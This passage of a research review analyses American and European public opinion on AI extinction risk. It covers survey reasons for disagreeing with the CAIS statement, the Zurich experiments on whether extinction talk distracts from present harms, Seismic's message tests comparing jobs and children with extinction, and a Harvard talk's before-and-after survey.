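Later in 2023, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans the reasons for their views on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could contain more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
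| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The statement itself probably encouraged the most common answer. Many people objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and might have accepted a weaker claim about AI's dangers. Others brought up climate change, which the statement didn't mention. Among the younger half, 43 per cent said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28 per cent of the older half.

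The people who answered "not yet" often saw no need to worry now because AI couldn't yet cause extinction, and they didn't discuss how long preparation might take. One respondent reasoned that disaster couldn't be close when Siri, Apple's voice assistant, still couldn't reliably take down their text messages. For this person, an everyday failure made catastrophe seem less likely. People who had encountered only the clumsy AI of 2023 had some excuse for drawing that conclusion, and the survey can't show how many would still draw it.

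People don't always know why they hold an opinion, so some of these reasons may be afterthoughts. The sample was also unweighted and young, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed. Even so, the order of the answers fits the polls described earlier, in which people worried about AI but ranked other problems above it.

### What news coverage can do

*Agenda-setting* is the theory that news coverage influences which issues people think about more than it influences their opinions on those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw coined the term after interviewing 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' ranking of the main issues closely matched the amount of coverage each had received. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) points out that the public also influences coverage, because journalists choose stories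 partly by what people are already discussing.

Concern about AI jumped in the months of 2023 when coverage multiplied, yet AI still hardly appears in the answers to Gallup's open question. This is closer to the reverse of what the theory would predict, which is that AI would move up people's list of problems while their opinions of it stayed much the same.

This doesn't refute the theory, because an issue's rank should depend on its share of all news, and AI's share was probably still small. Spread evenly over 18 sites, 842 articles a month is about one and a half per site per day. The search will have missed some, but large news sites publish far more than that about politics or the cost of living. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that coverage influences opinions especially when people have little personal experience of a technology. Most Americans had little experience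 of chatbots in 2023. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes another study, of newspaper headlines, which found that coverage increased and became more negative after ChatGPT's release.

There is more direct evidence that a single item can change people's answers. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed 350 Americans one of seven news items on extinction risk from AI, with 50 people per item. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reports that average concern rose after each item, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a 0 to 10 scale. In the Observatory's earlier study of 500 Americans and Dutch people, the average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. But neither study had a comparison group, and participants answered the same questions minutes apart, with an alarming article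 or video in between, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The researchers also didn't check whether the effect lasted, though they cite earlier research suggesting that about half of it might.

Most Americans don't dismiss such coverage as hype, so hype doesn't easily explain the low priority they give AI. In September 2025 Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that 21 per cent of Americans thought people were making AI out to be a bigger deal than it is, 36 per cent thought people described it about right, and 36 per cent thought people made too little of it. As Yam described it, the question wasn't limited to the news, so respondents may also have had advertising or colleagues in mind. Someone may also believe AI is a huge deal because it will replace office workers, without thinking about extinction.

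### Films, and words that make AI sound human

Dangerous machines were familiar from films long before ChatGPT. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Over the same decades, the New York Times published more optimistic than pessimistic coverage of AI. According to Yam, a notable share of the written answers in Pew's survey mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam couldn't recall any similar films about smartphones.

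Fiction thus gives people an example of AI catastrophe that comes easily to mind. But everyone knows it is made up, so it may either help people imagine the danger or make those who warn of it seem to be taking films too seriously. Few of those who rejected the 2023 statement gave science fiction as their reason, but anyone who left AI off their list for fear of looking silly would not have said so.

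For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. The scholars thought the dominant stories presented AI as either a threat or a miracle cure and left out ordinary uses such as cooking or cleaning. They believed this misled the public. They may be right, but the study didn't test the stories' effect on any audience.

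A related complaint is that journalists make AI sound human by writing that a program "thinks" or "decides", which could make readers imagine a mind with its own plans. Ryazanov and colleagues found that sentences presenting AI as a thinker or speaker rose from 190 to 1,011 after ChatGPT's release, but fell from 3.2 to 2.3 per cent of all sentences about AI.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026, they had Americans read seven or eight pages about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. Half read a version with human-like wording and half read one without it. For example, some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think",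 while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much the two groups' answers changed.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, Bayes factors can provide evidence that an effect is absent or tiny. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the one on losing control of AI, and was inconclusive on the thirteenth. Years of exposure to such wording might still have an effect that one sitting doesn't.

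Another 97 of the 815 participants read articles that warned openly of catastrophe. Afterwards, they were clearly more negative about AI's impact on society. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but this evidence is weaker because the questions on testing were different before and after, and the comparison had no neutral group. It was unclear whether the articles changed their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to what they had read about. So a frightening article can make people more negative about AI in general without clearly convincing them of the particular danger it describes.

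### Too few examples, or the wrong messengers

The warnings of 2023 may have changed priorities so little because they lacked examples. The signatories compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but people had just lived through a pandemic and had learned about Hiroshima at school, and they had no comparable example for AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists the lack of anything people can connect to their own lives as one of the barriers to messages about extinction. The "not yet" answers fit this explanation, as does the fact that AI does better when people are given a ready-made list.

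Asteroids are a problem for the simple form of this explanation. In the British survey, 25 per cent named an asteroid or some other cosmic event, nearly three times as many as named AI, though nobody alive has seen an asteroid destroy a city. People do know about the dinosaurs. A single famous case, even one 66 million years old, seems to be enough if it shows plainly how everyone would die. If so, a list of chatbot scams might do little to raise concern about catastrophic AI risk, however recent and close to home the scams are.

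The other explanation is distrust of the messengers. Three of the most prominent signatories of the May statement ran companies building the technology, and a listener could reasonably wonder whether they were advertising its power or asking for rules that would hamper smaller rivals. Quinnipiac found that most Americans now have little trust in such people. The Existential Risk Observatory's test of news items also hints that the source matters. The Economist's item raised awareness in 52 per cent of its readers and the two Fox News items in about 30 per cent of theirs, and participants trusted Fox News less. But the items also differed in content, and trusting a newspaper isn't the same as trusting the person it quotes. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, reports that fear and the credibility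 of the message were the two main factors in raising people's sense of risk. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important for winning their support for it.

However, most people agreed with the statement, and distrust of its signatories isn't among the reasons Rethink Priorities identified in the comments of those who didn't. Some respondents may not have known who had signed. Showing random groups the same statement with the names of company heads, the names of independent scientists or no names would show how much the signatories matter. Distrust could also increase concern, since people who think AI companies are reckless have more reason to fear what they build, and an executive who admits that his own product might kill people is not promoting it in the usual way.

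The timing of the open answers favours the first explanation. The share of Americans who named AI as a likely cause of extinction more than doubled between April 2024 and 2026, and AI executives probably didn't become much more trusted in those years. AI did become more capable, and people had real incidents to read about. But warnings and media coverage also increased, so the rise can't show that the incidents alone were responsible.

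## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms: the Zurich experiments

Some critics of the 2023 warnings about extinction from AI feared that the public and governments might stop paying attention to present harms such as wrongful arrests and biased hiring. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) of the University of Zurich tested whether the public was distracted in this way, in experiments with 10,800 participants, and found no consistent sign of it. They said much less about whether reading about present harms changes how people see catastrophic risk, which matters more here.

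### The charge of distraction

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editorial argues that such talk feeds a race between countries to develop AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also argues that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation.

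Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar charge in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they cited include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. They accused AI companies of using poor research to point regulators towards imaginary dangers. They called the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 toothless, and gave them as an example of such posturing.

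The claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms is strongest when it concerns lawmakers' time. Suppose the police arrest a man because a face-recognition program mistook him for someone else. A law requiring safety tests for future superintelligent systems does nothing for him, and the company that sold the program may be happy to support it. If that law takes up the only month a committee has for AI, he is worse off, even if every member cares about wrongful arrests as much as before.

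Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that extinction talk has the effects its critics describe, and found little. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Company heads signed the 2023 extinction statement, but so did many people with no financial interest in AI. The paper isn't neutral, since one of its seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Even so, the critics need evidence that the warnings, rather than ChatGPT, attracted the investment.

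Bender still held her view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies' warnings about their own products were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), a notice from the Tech Policy Lab, a research group at the University of Washington. She thinks the warnings hide harms such as environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

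### Whether attention is a fixed sum

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) replied to Nature with the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. Since AI might kill billions, he argues, even a small chance deserves serious attention, and people who want to set the risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof. He also asks why anyone should choose between present and future risks when good regulation has to deal with both.

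This shows that catastrophic risk deserves some attention, but not how much, or where the attention should come from. Price accepts that time and money are limited. The distraction charge needs the further assumption that attention to extinction comes out of a fixed allowance for AI. It could just as well come from something else. A newspaper that drops a football story to make room for one about extinction still has as much space for biased algorithms as before. The allowance certainly wasn't fixed in 2023, when the number of articles about AI multiplied within months. (Weber's finite pool of worry leaves the same question open.)

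American politicians do not seem to have been distracted from present harms in the months after the warnings. Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight discrimination by AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The Bletchley summit better supports the critics' case, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms.

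Funding for work on present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it awarded the League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation's support for the institute where Hanna works rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on present harms, though they didn't say how quickly.

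Google search data are more mixed. Searches for Bender, Buolamwini and other critics stayed about the same or rose after the spring of 2023. After controlling for general interest in AI, increases in searches about extinction risk were associated with slightly more searches for Bender and slightly fewer for "AI ethics" and "copyright", though people search for "copyright" for many reasons besides AI. Most other topics showed no clear link. A public dispute can draw attention to both sides, because reporters covering a warning about extinction usually want to quote someone who disagrees.

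We can't know from this what would have happened without the warnings. Present harms might have gained even more attention without them, since ChatGPT made almost every AI issue more prominent. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so the awards of August 2023 may reflect what their staff thought before the extinction statement.

Still, the record helped to change the mind of one critic, Arvind Narayanan, who had signed the reply to the extinction statement in 2023. Responding to the Zurich study, he said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his view more than a year earlier. He thought that talk of extinction had distracted neither individuals nor the groups that lobby for policies. He also said that the two camps had often benefited from each other's work since the executive order, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

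That suggests that worries about AI may be *complements*, so that action on one helps with the other. Brauner and Chan argued in the Time magazine article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's present problems could help prevent extinction. For example, an agency with the staff and legal power to inspect a hiring program for discrimination could use both to inspect a more advanced system for dangerous abilities. But a ban on deepfake pornography does nothing to keep AI under human control, and a company can make a system less biased without making it any easier to switch off. When a legislature has time for only one bill, it has to choose which of these problems to address.

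Much of the dispute is about how large the risks are. Someone who is sure that AI can't cause extinction will regard an hour of hearings on it as a waste even if it takes no attention from present harms, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten might accept losing a lot of that attention. An experiment on attention can't settle that disagreement, but it can test whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms.

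### How the experiments worked

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online studies in 2024, using Prolific participants balanced for ideology and gender. Study 1, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, recording their predictions in advance so that they couldn't pick convenient ones afterwards.

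Each study had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, along with the opening lines of each story. One group's headlines were about existential risks from AI, another's were about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant wouldn't affect the answers.

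Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, the statements concerned AI's *capability* to cause each one. The researchers later realised that asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem combined two questions. Someone who believed that AI could design a plague, but that nobody would let it, had no good way to answer.

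In Study 2 they therefore asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years (*likelihood*) and how significant it would be if it happened (*impact*). Study 3 included all three ratings, and every participant rated all the statements, whereas participants in the first two studies had rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about existential risk should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the differences between these two groups. A P value is the probability of finding a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. With 69 hypotheses, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if none were true, so Hoes and Gilardi also report adjusted P values, which set a stricter standard.

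| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
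| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

### What the headlines changed

The headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing existential harm. The effect was a modest rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. It appeared again in Study 3, but the ten-point version of the question showed an effect that was smaller relative to the length of the scale and could be due to chance.

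For immediate harms, six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. But several come from the same participants, so the six aren't independent, and only the Study 1 estimate is clearly different from zero. It suggests spillover, because people who had read about existential risk also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. However, that estimate comes from the capability question with the muddled wording, and the corresponding effect in Study 3 was smaller and no longer clear after adjustment.

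The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2. This is a plausible form of distraction, because someone who has just read about the end of humanity may think biased algorithms are as likely as before but mind them less. The adjusted P of 0.051 is so close to the usual threshold that it would be silly to dismiss the result for missing it.

A better reason for doubt is that the larger Study 3 found a slight rise. Its P values imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely among people like its participants. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points, small enough to be chance. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and Britons may react differently from Americans, but the article's main text doesn't report the two countries separately.

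The studies give good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual opinion, at least in the short run, but they can't exclude a small one. Hoes was similarly cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

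### What the ratings measure

The announcement's title overstates what the ratings show. In Study 3, participants in every group rated immediate harms higher than existential risks on capability and likelihood, and Gilardi took this to mean that people are much more worried about present risks. But biased algorithms and online misinformation already exist, so even people who are very worried about extinction would rate them as more likely in the next ten years than an event that has never happened. The likelihood ratings therefore don't show which risks worry people more.

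Strangely, participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate harms and of AI's benefits. Taken literally, this would mean that the end of humanity matters no more than a biased hiring program. Perhaps people gave a high number to anything serious, and the scale stopped at 10, leaving no room to rate extinction higher. They may also have rated the risks without picturing them, as one would expect if the danger feels abstract. Both explanations would produce the same ratings, so the study can't distinguish them.

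Ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because a participant can rate every risk highly. The distraction hypothesis concerns salience and priority when people can't attend to everything, more than it concerns belief. Studies 1 and 2 included measures that address this more directly: participants ranked AI's possible effects, rated the importance of other social issues, and could sign a petition for responsible AI development. The article's main text doesn't report the results of these measures.

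Reading five headlines once is also weak exposure compared with months of news. Repeated warnings might gradually crowd out other concerns, or people might get used to them and stop reacting. The control group read nothing, so part of any effect may come from simply being reminded of AI.

Even a perfect experiment on individuals could not settle the complaint of the man in the face-recognition example, which is about a committee's timetable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of making AI seem human, likewise treats the Zurich result as evidence against a simple version of distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The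 grants and policies of 2023 are better evidence on that point than the headline experiments, although they cover only a few months.

### The effect in the other direction

To tell whether everyday harms build support for long-term AI safety, we need to know whether people who read about bias and misinformation rated existential risks higher or lower than people who read nothing. The article's main text doesn't report this reverse comparison, and no later experiment seems to test it directly.

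Data to answer the question probably exist. In Study 3, the group that read about immediate risks also rated existential risks, and Hoes and Gilardi deposited their data in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 1,200 people. Judging by the study's other results, that would give a good chance of detecting a change of about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

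Stories about present harms may not affect concern about extinction in the same way that extinction stories affected concern about present harms in the Zurich experiments. A machine that could end humanity could presumably also take people's jobs, so a story about extinction gives readers a reason to expect lesser harms too. But a program that unfairly rejects job applicants because of their names gives readers no reason to think AI could escape human control. Stories about AI replacing skilled workers might do more to raise concern about extinction, because they at least imply that AI is capable.

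Hoes and Gilardi also used factor analysis, a method for finding which answers tend to go together, and found that ratings of existential risks and ratings of immediate risks formed separate groups. People therefore seem to treat the two as different subjects. This fits the prediction that news about one leaves opinions of the other unchanged, but it doesn't establish it. Distinct opinions can still move together, as participants' opinions of the two kinds of capability did in Study 1.

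Everyday harms could also help without changing anyone's view of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that they can make AI as a whole more important in politics, and an issue that politicians have to take seriously gives long-term AI safety more opportunities. But all the new attention may go to the harm that attracted it. Suppose a voter becomes angry about AI because a hiring program turned down her son. The company apologises and fixes the program, an independent test confirms that it now treats applicants fairly, and she concludes that the problem with AI has been dealt with. Her concern, though real, ends with the fix. It would have spilled over if the same news had left her distrustful of the company's next, more powerful system.

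Some people who worry about extinction complain that American officials came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns against bias, which had become a partisan subject, and so stopped listening before anyone could explain the risk of extinction. This is an impression from people who talk to officials, and nobody seems to have measured it. If they are right, concern about present harms could reduce political support for long-term AI safety even if no voter became less worried about catastrophe.

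## Message tests: jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors advise campaigners building public demand for safer AI to talk first about lost jobs and harm to children, because warnings of extinction leave most people unmoved. They accept that AI could wipe out humanity and hope that anger about everyday harms will produce laws that also reduce that danger.

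The co-authors have a stake in the answer. Trippenbach and one colleague work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Seismic was already thinking along these lines three months before it tested any messages, when it announced in the press release for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) that the public was "ready to mobilize" because AI was affecting their own lives.

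### Why talk of extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons, the first of which is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded that they will die defend themselves by playing down the message or holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. If so, a warning as blunt as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book about AI, would get people's attention but not keep it.

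Experiments on AI give this idea little support. In the Oxford dissertation described earlier, fear raised people's sense of risk. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, participants who read about catastrophe didn't dismiss what they read either, and became more negative about AI's effect on society. But Hou and colleagues paid people to read the articles and discarded the answers of anyone who failed a comprehension test. Outside a study, people who dislike thinking about death can stop reading such articles.

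Nuclear war is a difficult case for this premise. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear attack on the United States, affected public opinion even though it was full of death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had learned about Hiroshima and that many people still remembered the Second World War. That may explain why the danger felt real to viewers, but it doesn't explain why the film's vivid reminders of death didn't drive them away.

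The second reason is that people underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every six months is 16 times as large after two years and 1,024 times as large after five. Someone who expects it to grow every six months by the same amount as in the first six will guess 5 and 11 times. Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself seem far-fetched. This underestimation could help explain why some people answered "not yet" to the extinction statement in 2023. But it isn't much of a reason to talk about jobs instead, since people who underestimate AI's progress should also underestimate how many jobs it will take.

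The third reason, a lack of personal reference points, is closest to the idea that the danger feels abstract. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which they call the *self-reference effect*. A parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming her child, but she has nothing in her own life to compare with an AI takeover. However, the effect is mainly about memory, and people who remember a message may not go on to write to a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they draw on research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI.

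### What people in five countries worried about

In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Yet AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

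Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several things making life harder and less secure, rather than as a separate problem, and worry about it in terms of the problems they already have. As with Gallup's open question, someone who names unemployment may be thinking partly of AI. If so, campaigners could reach that person by talking about work, without first persuading them to list AI as a problem.

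AI may have risen up the list since then. GZERO Media reported in June 2026 that just over a third of people in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. That poll covered different countries and asked a different question, so comparing the two results can't show whether concern has risen.

Claims also conflict about whether warnings of catastrophe are backfiring. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60 per cent. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post that supports their strategy, Seismic found that such concern fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. A single survey can't show a trend, so the 67 per cent figure presumably comes from another poll, perhaps with different wording. It would be unwise to conclude from the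 reported fall that the warnings are making people less concerned.

Seismic also sorted its respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and the world, and looked for groups that were both worried and likely to act. The paper recommends two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20 million people, use AI eagerly but are twice as likely as average to think it could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million, worry more about climate change, future generations and the use of AI in war. They feel that their own jobs are fairly safe, which makes them an odd choice for campaigners who believe that people need a personal stake before they will act.

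### How the message test worked

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

Pollsters call this method *maximum difference scaling*. It prevents participants from giving everything a high score, as they could in the Zurich experiments. Together, the participants answered 15,945 questions with four messages each, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. Suppose they picked one message as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 700 times. The simplest score is the difference divided by the number of appearances, which is 500 / 3,540, or about +0.14. A message would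 score +1 if people always picked it as the most compelling, −1 if they always picked it as the least compelling, and 0 if they picked it equally often as each.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did well, with similar scores, so the theme's success didn't depend on a single message. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Participants were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

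### What last place means

These scores measure only how the messages compare with one another. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores average about zero, and some message has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive. The ranking could be the same whether a jobs message persuaded 12 in 100 readers to sign a petition and an extinction message persuaded 10, or the figures were 2 and 0. In the first case, the extinction message would be well worth sending. Trippenbach and colleagues would have needed a group that saw no message to tell these cases apart. Their conclusion that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action" therefore goes beyond what the test can show.

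The participants also didn't have to take any action. The aim was to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but people can be wrong about what would make them act.

One catastrophic theme, weapons of mass destruction, did better than the everyday themes of inequality and mental health, even though hardly anyone has personal experience of such weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this partly to worries about global security at the time. It may also matter that everyone understands who would use such a weapon and how people would die. Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans fear people misusing AI than fear AI acting alone fits this explanation. The extinction messages may have been weak more because they lacked a clear culprit and a clear chain of events than because they felt remote from people's lives.

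Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message was about an AI therapist that was good until it made the speaker doubt what was real. That message did so badly that the theme's average would have been about zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that plain statements of risk worked better than this kind of storytelling, at least for jobs and children. Another forum post, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from a different study and recommends vivid stories with a human face. A better-written extinction message might have ranked higher.

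Evidence from Britain supports the low rank of extinction but not the high rank of jobs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026. The Social Change Lab, a research organisation, had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index from 0 to 100, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The researchers probably set the top score at 100, in which case 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing a petition is much better evidence of action than choosing between slogans, but the overall total doesn't show which topic persuaded people to sign.

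Campaigners can use more than one theme. After focus groups in July and August 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommended starting with current problems, then moving to emerging ones and finally to future catastrophe.

### An hour on extinction at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks campaigners should state the danger plainly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he complains that many people who understand the danger are too timid, especially in Washington. He argues that talking about something milder is useless at best because it doesn't direct attention to the real problem. His evidence is mostly the endorsements his book attracted, which surprised a friend who had helped draft a Californian AI safety bill.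 Endorsements show what prominent people are willing to say, which may be quite different from what persuades the public.

A talk Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 provides some evidence on ordinary listeners. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer who raised objections. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers to the same question before and after the event. They were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

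The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, but this overstates the change, because 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Another 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their minds more.

| Had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
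| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The first row is evidence against the idea that people instinctively reject talk of their own death, because nobody in that group became less worried. But the group had only 15 people, all of whom had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title, so people who can't bear the subject would have stayed away.

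Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the talk, agreement rose to 96 per cent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Because so many people agreed at the start, the event could show little about whether such a talk persuades sceptics.

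The results leave out half of the roughly 180 people who attended, and those who weren't impressed may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. Some who did fill it in may have given higher answers because they felt the speaker expected it. There was no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits and don't claim the result applies to other audiences.

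The Harvard survey and the message test are compatible. A single sentence about extinction can fail to interest people who didn't ask for it, even though an hour of argument persuades some of those who came to listen. A campaign would first need to get people to listen, and everyday harms might be a better way to do that. Neither study tested whether people who come because they're worried about their jobs would stay to hear about extinction.

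### Worry about jobs that stays private

Jobs came first in the American message test. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, while only 5 per cent expected more. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that Trippenbach and colleagues cite found that 71 per cent were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently.

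Europeans are divided about AI's effect on work. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank, reported that Swedes expected AI to worsen unemployment, and that this worry was more common in Sweden than in the five countries Seismic surveyed. But Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey for the European Union, in which more than 60 per cent of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively. They point out that European workers generally have stronger legal protection than Americans, which may make automation less frightening.

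Here too, people worry more about others' jobs than about their own. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 70 per cent of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities, while 30 per cent of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. In April 2025, the figures were 56 and 21 per cent. White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally pessimistic about jobs in general.

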